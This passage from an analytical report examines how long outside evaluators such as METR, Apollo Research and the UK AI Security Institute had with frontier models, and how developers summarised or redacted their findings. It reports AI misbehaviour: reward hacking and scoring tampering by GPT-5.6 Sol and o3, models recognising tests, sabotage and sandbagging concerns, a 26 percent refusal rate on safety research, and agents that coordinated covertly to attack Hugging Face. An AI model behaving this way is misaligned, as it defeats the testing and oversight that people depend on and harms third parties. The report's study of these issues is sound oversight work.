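Much of the work happens outside the test runs. The Code asks companies to supply engineering support for inspecting results, so that evaluators can find bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose running a set of tests takes a day, reading the results takes another and repairing the tests takes a third. An evaluator with three working days can complete one pass but has no time to run the repaired tests, while an evaluator with twenty can complete six passes. More computers would shorten the test run but would help much less with reading and repair.

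Charnock and colleagues assumed the same number of staff when they compared short and long evaluation windows, so extra days always meant extra hours of expert work. Actual evaluations differ in staffing as well as length, and six people can do more in a week than one person can in three. Readers can therefore better judge how much work went into an evaluation if the report gives person-hours as well as dates.

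Reading the transcripts can greatly change the result. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold depending on how it scored the model's cheating. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. An evaluator that relied on the automatic scores would have credited the model with solving such tasks. A rushed evaluation can therefore overstate a model's capabilities as well as understate them. METR also suspected that the rate of cheating depended partly on its prompts and the exact wording of the instructions. To find out how much, an evaluator would have to reword them and run the tasks again.

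Repeat trials matter most when successes are rare. For example, OpenAI saw the ChatGPT agent's one successful network attack only when it ran the exercise again. That single success showed that the agent could carry out the attack.

More time may be a poor substitute for the right access, however. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the investigators did only slightly better with more hours, and by then they were also allowed to train the models.

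New tests take the longest to develop. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build special software around the model or rerun tests that failed. They rely instead on public benchmarks and basic prompting, and mostly find the obvious problems. This is a particular problem when the model recognises familiar tests. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the further experiments it had in mind would have taken too long to develop.

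### The 2025 dispute over OpenAI's testing time

In April 2025, days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the process. The newspaper said that some testers had less than a week for o3, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was confident in its methods.

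The public dates support part of the report. OpenAI started recruiting GPT-4's outside testers seven months before release, which fits the six-month figure. GPT-4o's red-teamers had up to two and a half months, and METR had a week with GPT-4.5. The time fell steeply, but the work also differed, since the experts explored a chatbot by hand and METR ran a fixed set of agent tasks.

The o3 claim is harder to assess. METR had at least 15 days, but that doesn't contradict the newspaper, which reported "less than a week" for only some of the testers. Later that year OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit surveying AI companies, that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. An assessor could therefore have had weeks with some version of o3 and only days with the last one.

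The time METR had to evaluate OpenAI's models grew from five working days for o1-preview to about 15 for GPT-5. This is evidence against a steady decline, but it is still far less than the six months for GPT-4.

### Can a short window be enough?

OpenAI's argument about automation has some merit. An evaluator with a finished set of tests can run hundreds of them overnight, and software can do a first reading of the transcripts, as METR's monitor did with GPT-5. A week may be plenty of time to find out whether a new model scores higher than the last one on the same tests.

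But the tests have become more demanding too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations prompted models as a user would prompt a chatbot. Someone evaluating an agent has to set up tools and an environment, wait while the model works through a long task, and then establish how it got its answer. Automation saves the most time on tests that already work, and helps less when the model does something nobody expected, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. A company that argues that automation saves time should be able to say which steps it automated and who checked the output.

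Access to early checkpoints is a better justification for a short window on the final model. An evaluator can use an unfinished model to find bugs in its tests, then repeat the tests on the final model in a few days. If the evaluator instead spends a long time on one fixed checkpoint, the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues warn that after 20 business days the tested version may be too different from the released one.

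The value of the early work therefore depends on how close the checkpoint was to the final model. Apollo Research lists the GPT-5.5 checkpoint as final and representative, the GPT-5.4 one as "near-final" and the Claude Opus 4 one as an early snapshot. It is reasonable for an evaluator to spend several weeks on a similar checkpoint and then a few days on the final model. An evaluator who tests only an early snapshot could report a problem that the developer later fixed, or miss one that later training introduced.

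A short window is easiest to justify when the model is a small update to one that outsiders have already examined at length. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, half the benchmark. From three weeks with GPT-5, it had already concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating on their own. METR therefore had the narrower job of checking whether the new model was still an incremental development. It judged the model a "low-risk incremental improvement", with no critical changes to its design, to what it could do in the world or to the incentives in its training. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5.

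That judgement rested partly on what OpenAI had told METR, since an outsider can't tell from a model's answers how its training has changed. Small steps also add up, and seven months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, though METR did not consider that figure robust.

The Code partly addresses this. To count as "similarly safe or safer", a model must score no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment. This last condition appears to stop a company from excusing each model by comparing it to another excused model.

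A version number doesn't help in judging any of this, because the company chooses it. Before accepting "only a small update" as the reason for a three-day test, a reader should check which model in the series an outside evaluator last tested at length and what the company has changed since.

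## When have evaluators said their access or time was insufficient?

The number of working days gives outsiders only a rough idea of whether an evaluation was rushed. The evaluators know whether they finished what they planned, and a few have said publicly that they did not. Most known statements come from METR and Apollo Research and concern OpenAI and Anthropic models.

METR made an early statement of this kind in September 2024, about OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Neither model did better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities", meaning it didn't know how much more they could do than they had done in its tests. The models had improved a good deal after small changes to the software around them, and many of their remaining failures looked fixable.

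### One week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet

METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and called the results preliminary. According to PulseAugur's *METR finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows strong AI R&D capabilities*, an automated news summary, the model matched human experts on some AI research tasks when given enough time. METR saw no dangerous autonomous ability in the model.

The short week weakens the second finding much more than the first. If a model has matched the experts on a task without cheating, further testing won't undo that result. But "no dangerous autonomy" is a claim about what the model can't do, and another week spent on better tools or prompts might have disproved it.

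Readers also had to wait for the caveat. Anthropic released the model in February 2025, and METR's report is dated 4 April. In the meantime, readers had Anthropic's system card, which devotes less than one of its more than 40 pages to third-party assessments.

### What OpenAI kept and dropped on o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, METR said it had tested o3 and o4-mini in "a relatively short time" and only with "simple agent scaffolds". TechCrunch quoted these words in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task step by step. METR expected the models to score higher with more effort to elicit their abilities.

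OpenAI published its system card on the same day as METR's report. In the card, OpenAI (2025) summarised METR's findings in about a page and changed or omitted some of the caveats.

| What METR wrote | What OpenAI wrote in its summary |
|---|---|
| The evaluation took "a relatively short time" | The work "spanned 15 days", with no comment on whether that was enough |
| METR used only "simple agent scaffolds" | Nothing |
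| Higher performance is probably possible with more elicitation | Nothing about these scores, but "accounting for known elicitation gaps" may matter for robust assurances in general |
| Capability testing before release is not sufficient "by itself" to manage risk | Testing a fully trained model allows outsiders to give only "limited safety assurances" |

In the card, OpenAI included METR's general point that capability tests have limits but left out its doubts about this particular test, including its view that the scores it measured were probably too low.

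METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Its caveats suggest that these figures are closer to a minimum than to a measurement of what the models can do, which is how they look in the card. The short evaluation could still support several conclusions, including that both models outperformed other public models and exceeded METR's earlier projections. METR also caught o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1 percent of attempts. In one task, which asked the model to speed up a computation, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. More time would not have overturned those findings. METR's conclusion that the results did not point to significant catastrophic risk is less secure, because it depends partly on how capable the models are at their best.

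The card also contains signs of missing access. METR saw no signs of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but OpenAI's summary adds that sandbagging might not show up there and that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested the same models for deception, also suggested examining the reasoning as a further step. Apparently neither evaluator had been able to do so. A reader could take both remarks as ideas for future research and miss that they describe a gap in the completed tests.

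The card is also unclear about which version METR tested. OpenAI's introduction to the outside assessments states that assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but the passage on METR mentions only "earlier checkpoints". Someone who read only the introduction would probably assume that METR's scores came from models very close to the released ones.

OpenAI labelled the passage as its own summary and linked to METR's full report, where readers could quickly find every caveat. It also kept several unflattering findings, including the cheating. But it left out METR's expectation that more effort would produce higher scores, a caveat that fits in one short sentence and changes the meaning of the figures beside it.

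METR's statement doesn't establish that OpenAI refused it more time or was responsible for the simple scaffolds. Evaluators sometimes set such limits themselves, which can reflect their own budget and priorities. When METR tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025, with no company involved and no release date to meet, it spent roughly one working day on elicitation for each, and it listed this as a limitation there too. A deadline or a refusal would be better evidence that the developer was responsible.

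### "Fairly short notice" for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Chen reports that Anthropic, the developer, wrote in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the outside testers had worked at "fairly short notice" and with "very rapid turnaround". Chen also cites a paper by Stein and colleagues that says Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute both had less than a week.

Short notice and a short access window are separate problems. An evaluator who knows a month ahead that a model is coming can prepare tests, reserve staff and check that the software works, and may then get a lot done in five days. With only a week's notice, the evaluator has to spend part of those five days preparing. Evaluators often report when access began, but hardly ever when the developer first told them to expect it.

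When Anthropic's researchers looked inside Sonnet 4.5, they found that signs of evaluation awareness had risen dramatically during training. Familiar tests are least informative about a model like that, and evaluators had little time to devise unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic deserves some credit for an admission it could easily have left out, but readers still can't tell from it which findings suffered. "Short notice" might mean that Apollo skipped half its tests, or that its staff worked through a weekend to finish them all.

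### Why Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo went further with Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give a verdict. It was testing the model for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend. Apollo received its first checkpoint twelve days before Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026, and had fewer than twelve days for testing, according to Chen.

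In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model often remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that it could not learn much more without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment. It co-wrote and endorsed a statement in Anthropic's system card asking readers not to count the testing as evidence "for or against the alignment" of the model.

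A well-aligned model would behave well in Apollo's tests, but so might a badly aligned one that recognised them. If both would behave well, a clean result can't help anyone tell them apart.

Observers have disagreed about how much a lack of time was to blame. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz took the statement to mean that Apollo hadn't been given enough time, and suspected that Anthropic might still be interested only in outside tests that fit into a few days. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, emphasized the method instead, commenting that it was getting harder to distinguish an aligned model from one that was merely responding to the test. Both explanations fit the statement, since evaluation awareness made the existing tests uninformative and the release date left no time to build better ones. It is unclear from the statement whether Apollo asked for a delay or whether Anthropic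 would have agreed to one.

Anthropic introduced Apollo's statement by writing that the work "did not yield conclusive results". This is true, but a little softer than Apollo's own wording. It can suggest that Apollo ran the full set of tests and got a mixed answer, whereas Apollo stopped after the preliminary round because it thought the remaining tests would be uninformative. Anthropic printed both versions together so readers can compare them, which is much better than publishing a summary alone.

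The AI Security Institute, by contrast, published findings on the same model, Opus 4.6, with a list of limitations, after three working days with an early snapshot. It checked whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally, and found no instances. It also found that Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26 percent of interactions, compared with 62 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 60 percent for Opus 4.5.

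The refusal figures are credible despite the short testing period because they compare three models on the same tasks, the difference is large, and Anthropic saw a similar drop in its own tests. The finding of no sabotage is much weaker, as the institute explained. The model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident it would not be caught. The institute had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and none involving other kinds of harm.

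Evaluation awareness also affected the institute's tests, though less visibly. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 percent of interactions, against about 11 percent for the two older models. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80 percent of the time, more often than either older model. Apollo reported that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested a great deal. The two evaluators used different tests and perhaps different checkpoints, which may explain the difference. The institute's low figure is not reassuring in any case, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

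The institute stated that it had three days, but did not say that this was too few. Mowshowitz argued that it was enough only for limited automated tests. Anthropic included the institute's limitations in full in the card, then wrote that the findings "largely corroborate" its internal analysis. That is fair for the refusal rates. The agreement on sabotage is less convincing, because the model often detected that it was being tested in Anthropic's own tests too.

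Caveats can also disappear when a developer cites the outside work again in a later document. Anthropic later wrote a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. According to a review by METR (2026), one of the report's central claims was that an assessment drawing on several sources, including "external testing", had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The claim is defensible, since the institute's tests were external and found no sabotage. But a reader could not tell from it that Apollo, the other outside group that had set out to test the model's alignment, had specifically asked that its work not count either way.

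### Six days on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym found a way to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. Although the three were investigating a past incident, they faced the same limits on time and access as evaluators who test models before release. Much of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is about these limits.

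The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. In draft reports, they told OpenAI that the data were incomplete and that they had questions about how it had built the datasets. OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the unauthorised message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they ended up with slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on that board.

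The extra days corrected at least one substantial misunderstanding. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work. A report written after the first two days could have missed one of the main organisers.

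Other limits remained to the end:

- The investigators could not run the model that had driven most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems. They could ask for more, and OpenAI supplied further datasets several times.
- They did not have time to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. That model had itself taken part in the attack, in a smaller role. The investigators did not catch it lying about the transcripts, but said they might not have noticed.
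- Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. How the behaviour arose in training was also outside the agreed questions.

Within those limits, the evaluators could describe in detail what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave, but they could not say whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

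Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI published its own account on the same day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the outsiders' work as a "third-party assessment of the model behavior observed during the incident" that informed the company's own analysis. That description is accurate and keeps to the agreed scope. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wrote that the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was not part of their job. But readers who find METR's name in OpenAI's report might wrongly assume that METR had checked it.

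### Companies without a public complaint

METR's list of model evaluations includes no Google, Meta or xAI model, so METR has published no caveats about insufficient access or time for them. This doesn't mean those companies treat evaluators better. Google and Meta took part in METR's joint risk assessment in early 2026, and METR acknowledges receiving access and free use from xAI, but neither fact shows how much time outsiders have with a new model before its release.

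Counting the evaluators who publicly said they had too little time is a poor way to compare companies, because a company that gave outsiders no access before release would receive no such complaints and rank best. The AI Security Institute, for example, got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after Google had released the model.

The same problem arises when evaluators take part but publish nothing themselves. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini names the American and British government institutes among those with early access and lists the subjects they were to test. The passage gives no findings or dates. Mowshowitz noted that the public also learned nothing from the tests of Opus 4.6 by CAISI, the American institute. CAISI had one week with that model, and outsiders don't know whether it considered that enough.

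### What silence means

Evaluators who don't complain may have had enough time, but they may also be bound by a contract that rules out complaints, or worry about not being invited back. Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about a related worry. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents in future, and wrote that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

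There is some evidence that evaluators can criticize a developer and still be invited back. Less than three months after METR complained about o3, OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint of GPT-5, and METR had three weeks for that evaluation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered part of a risk report Anthropic issued in February 2026, stated flatly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still worked with METR on its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that September.

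METR may be a special case, however. It is one of the best-known evaluators, so a company that dropped it after a critical report would attract attention. A small firm with one large client has less protection. If a company stopped inviting an evaluator because of a complaint, the public would probably never find out.

A hypothetical example shows how much a reader can learn from a complaint or its absence. Suppose half of 200 evaluations are rushed, and evaluators complain publicly about 40 percent of those. They also complain about 5 percent of the adequate ones, perhaps because they wanted to do more than the question required.

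| | Public complaint | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Adequate | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 45 | 155 | 200 |

Of the 45 evaluations that led to a complaint, 40 (89 percent) were rushed. Of the 155 that led to none, 60 (39 percent) were rushed. Under these assumptions, a complaint raises the probability that an evaluation was rushed from 50 to 89 percent, while the absence of one lowers it only to 39 percent, so hearing no complaint is only slightly reassuring.

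The absence of a complaint about rushed testing is more reassuring when evaluators can speak freely. Suppose 100 evaluations were rushed and 100 were adequate, and evaluators complain about 5 of the adequate ones. If contracts and caution limit complaints to 10 percent of the rushed evaluations, 90 rushed and 95 adequate evaluations draw no complaint. The chance that one of these was rushed is 49 percent, barely below the 50 percent for all evaluations. If evaluators complain about 90 percent of the rushed evaluations, only 10 of the 105 that draw no complaint were rushed, or about 10 percent.

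Candour can make an evaluator look bad, as the same figures show. Suppose two evaluators each carry out 100 rushed and 100 adequate evaluations. One complains publicly about 90 percent of the rushed ones, the other about 10 percent, and both complain about 5 percent of the adequate ones. The first will have made 95 public complaints and the second 15, although they worked under identical conditions. A reader who counted complaints would conclude that the first evaluator did poor work or that its clients treated it badly. A developer choosing between the two might prefer the second because it complains less.

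When a report doesn't mention limits on time or access, the evaluator's earlier reports are the best guide to how much the omission means. METR has often stated how long it had and what it could not do, including when no company was involved, so an omission by METR is more informative than the same omission by a firm that has never described its conditions. For instance, METR gave the length of its work on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but not on GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a reason to ask METR how long it had, but it is weak evidence that the test was rushed, because METR disclosed so much else about the conditions.

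## Who decided what was published?

When a report omits something, the developer may have made that choice rather than the evaluator. Developers often have a right of pre-publication review, which lets them request or require changes before the report is released. Depending on the contract, they may be able to correct a wrong figure or stop the report altogether. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers largely control what the public learns from an evaluation. Even unpaid evaluators can face limits on what they report.

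### From correcting errors to writing the only account

The table lists the main forms of control, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | What the developer can do | What a reader may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Point out errors, which the evaluator may or may not correct | Usually nothing |
| Delay | Hold the findings back for a time | A gap between the end of testing and publication |
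| Redaction requests | Ask the evaluator to remove passages | A note about the request, if the evaluator may mention it |
| Binding redaction | Remove certain kinds of information, whatever the evaluator thinks | Blacked-out passages, a redaction statement, or a conclusion with little evidence beside it |
| Approval of the whole text | Stop the report or any part of it | A note that the developer approved the text, or nothing if the developer refused |
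| Summary only | Publish the findings solely in its own document | A paragraph in the system card and no report from the evaluator |

The strongest forms of control over publication can be the hardest to detect. A reader can see a blacked-out passage, but not a report that a company refused to approve. Delay by the developer is also hard to identify, because evaluators need time to write. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 5 November, and a reader can't tell from the dates alone whether Anthropic delayed it.

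Some contracts combine several forms of control over publication. One clause in OpenAI's contract excerpts treats a tester's findings as confidential if the model isn't public on the proposed publication date, which in effect delays publication until the model is released. Under this clause, the tester still needs written approval after the release. Another, less restrictive excerpt exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions and ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets.

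Companies don't always use all the power a contract gives them. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and would not judge its conclusions about risk. METR could also freely publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public. OpenAI therefore acted as if it could only redact the post, although it had the power to block conclusions based on non-public information. OpenAI lists METR's GPT-5 report, published the year before, among the work it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy.

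A company's veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator may soften a draft to avoid a refusal. Neither side then has a deletion to disclose. METR stated that OpenAI's review left its conclusions and tone unchanged, which is reassuring about the review but doesn't rule out that METR was cautious in the first draft.

In September 2026, METR drafted a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). The summary appeared in Anthropic's system card and on METR's website. This process protects readers more than a summary the company writes alone, such as OpenAI's page on METR's tests of o3, because the evaluator can refuse to approve the text. But readers see only the wording that both sides accepted, and can't tell what METR wrote first.

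### What evaluators agreed to in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Some evaluators then published their terms in unusual detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the conditions of its agreement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes Anthropic's rights.

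| Evaluator and company | What the company may have removed | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | What access it asked for and was refused, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, on request, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Its conditions and limits, and how redactions affect its conclusions |
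| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic used its right, and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed |

Transluce has editorial control over its report, and its *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out funding that would give a funder such control. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it will study at least one. If that model deceived its testers in a tenth of runs while the released models almost never did, the public report would contain only the reassuring result. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers would learn of the problem.

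OpenAI has a commercial reason for this restriction, since results on an unreleased model could show rivals what is coming. But the restriction also keeps the public from learning much of what they would want to know. OpenAI described its first round of these assessments as focusing on models "during training and internal use", and Transluce can't write about some of those models.

Apollo plans two reports, one on the incentives in training and another on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that there is a process for getting attestations about things assessors learn informally.

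Attestation helps catch errors, because an engineer may be wrong or may be guessing about another team's work. But it also lets the company decide whether an employee's account becomes public. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and Apollo would need logs or other evidence to report it. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, but if it did, readers still wouldn't learn about the monitor.

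Goodfire, which studies what goes on inside models, has a looser arrangement. OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience for its findings, and it will publish lessons as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire will probably publish only some of its findings.

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions under their agreement. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both reports can be true, because a company that cannot veto a conclusion can still redact the evidence for it.

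Three weeks later, in its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping its rivals speed up their own work.

So Anthropic kept its promise not to block the verdict, but readers could check only a small part of the reasoning. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. Outside experts needed to see this evidence because experts could reasonably disagree about it. The redactions would have mattered less if the evidence had clearly pointed one way, because readers could then have taken METR's word for it.

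### The right to disclose one's own limits

OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. An evaluator with these rights can tell readers what it asked for, what the company refused or removed, and how much that affected the conclusion, without revealing the confidential material.

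Suppose developers remove something important from 30 of every 100 reports. If evaluators can't mention redactions, all 100 look complete, and readers have to allow for a 30 percent chance that any one of them isn't. If evaluators always disclose such redactions, readers know which 30 reports are affected and can trust the other 70 more. Developers also have less to gain from cutting an embarrassing passage, because readers will know that something important was removed.

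This works only if readers know that the evaluator has the right and routinely uses it. Otherwise a report without a warning might be complete, or its author might not be free to say that it isn't. METR deals with this by putting a redaction statement at the top of its reports, even when there is little to disclose. Three of its statements from 2026 differ in useful ways:

- In the joint report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that nothing else important to its conclusions had been redacted, except where it explicitly said so.
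- In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it wrote that it had described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.
- In the November assessment of Anthropic's research, it warned that most of the best evidence was missing, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

For the joint report, each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to a METR post on backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Companies with similar powers can therefore use them very differently, and a contract that permits heavy redaction doesn't prove that anything was redacted.

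An evaluator's account of the limits on its work can be incomplete. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information. The evaluator also decides which redactions count as important. Even an evaluator that reports every refused request will miss documents that nobody told it about.

An evaluator who has read a company's private documents can also warn readers when the public version leaves something out. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and discussed the redactions in the public version. For the February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld and tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

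Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why it is useful to compare public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

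The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, but a reader who had only the public report could not have known how close the guess was or how unsure the company had been.

METR's review also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's redaction rights did not stop METR from publishing this view, but they made it harder for anyone else to judge who was right.

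### What the companies' reasons justify

Developers have good reasons to read a report before it comes out. Some details could help people misuse a model, and others, such as how much computing power went into training, are valuable to competitors. Anthropic gives both as reasons why it can't share everything relevant to safety with the public, and presents deep access for evaluators as a substitute. Developers can also catch evaluators' mistakes, and may need time to fix a flaw before criminals hear about it.

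OpenAI set out its own position in September 2026, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the document contains four areas for assessment and seven principles for how the work should run. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. OpenAI also wrote that assessors should have enough access to challenge its assumptions and "reach their own conclusions" about its safeguards.

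These reasons support some forms of control much better than others. To correct errors, a developer needs to see a draft and reply to it, but it doesn't need final approval. OpenAI's 2025 policy goes further by making publication depend on the company's approval for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. When METR and Anthropic disagree about whether a model plausibly crossed a threshold, each might think the other has the facts wrong. If one side can withhold approval until the other corrects what it considers an error, the public may never learn that they disagreed. A published reply from the company would correct a real mistake just as well.

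Giving a developer time to fix flaws justifies delaying publication, but only for some findings. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities. It defines these narrowly, as reproducible problems that are widely agreed to be undesirable, that malicious actors could soon exploit, and that have a specific and feasible technical fix. A universal jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, could qualify. Transluce puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

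Delaying publication is easier to justify for a working jailbreak than for a finding about how a model behaves. Attackers can use a published jailbreak the same day, but they gain little from learning that a model often lies about having finished its work, while users who learn this know to check. There is also usually no quick technical fix to wait for. A delay is hard to defend if the developer releases the model in the meantime, because people will start relying on it without knowing about the problem. Readers could see how long the developer had if there were a fixed maximum delay and the report gave the dates when the developer received the finding and when it was published. The protocols for OpenAI's new assessors, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, have a heading for disclosure periods of this kind.

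The need to protect hazardous details and trade secrets can justify a company in requiring redactions, since an evaluator may not realise that a harmless-looking number reveals something about a model's design. But the company can remove the number and let the evaluator disclose the removal. It would rarely need to remove the evaluator's judgement that a risk is high or that a safeguard failed. Apollo's terms with OpenAI come close to this approach, because OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

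Deciding what to publish is difficult when the evidence is itself a trade secret. If a company's internal experiments show how AI is speeding up its research, publishing them might help rivals speed up too, which could be bad for safety as well as for business. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives the main argument for publishing. The science of loss-of-control risk is young, with no settled methods and few claims that anyone can cleanly verify. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement.

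Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about methods, such as how an evaluator tried to detect deception and where the attempt failed. Other researchers could test and improve those methods without learning how to train a better model. The argument is weaker for information about a company's training data or its plans for the next model. Some results fall in between, and a company could publish these as rounded figures, or after a few months, when rivals would gain less from them.

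A developer's right to approve the whole text is the hardest to justify by any of these reasons, since narrower rights meet each of them. Its best defence is that a company may share far more with an evaluator if its lawyers can block publication of anything they failed to foresee. METR called the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward" and supported trying out such arrangements without the friction of formal oversight. A heavily redacted report by someone who read the model's private reasoning may well be worth more than an uncensored one by someone who saw only the public chatbot. But that defends the veto as a temporary condition of access, and it gives readers no reason to treat the resulting report as oversight.

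### When a company publishes only its best result

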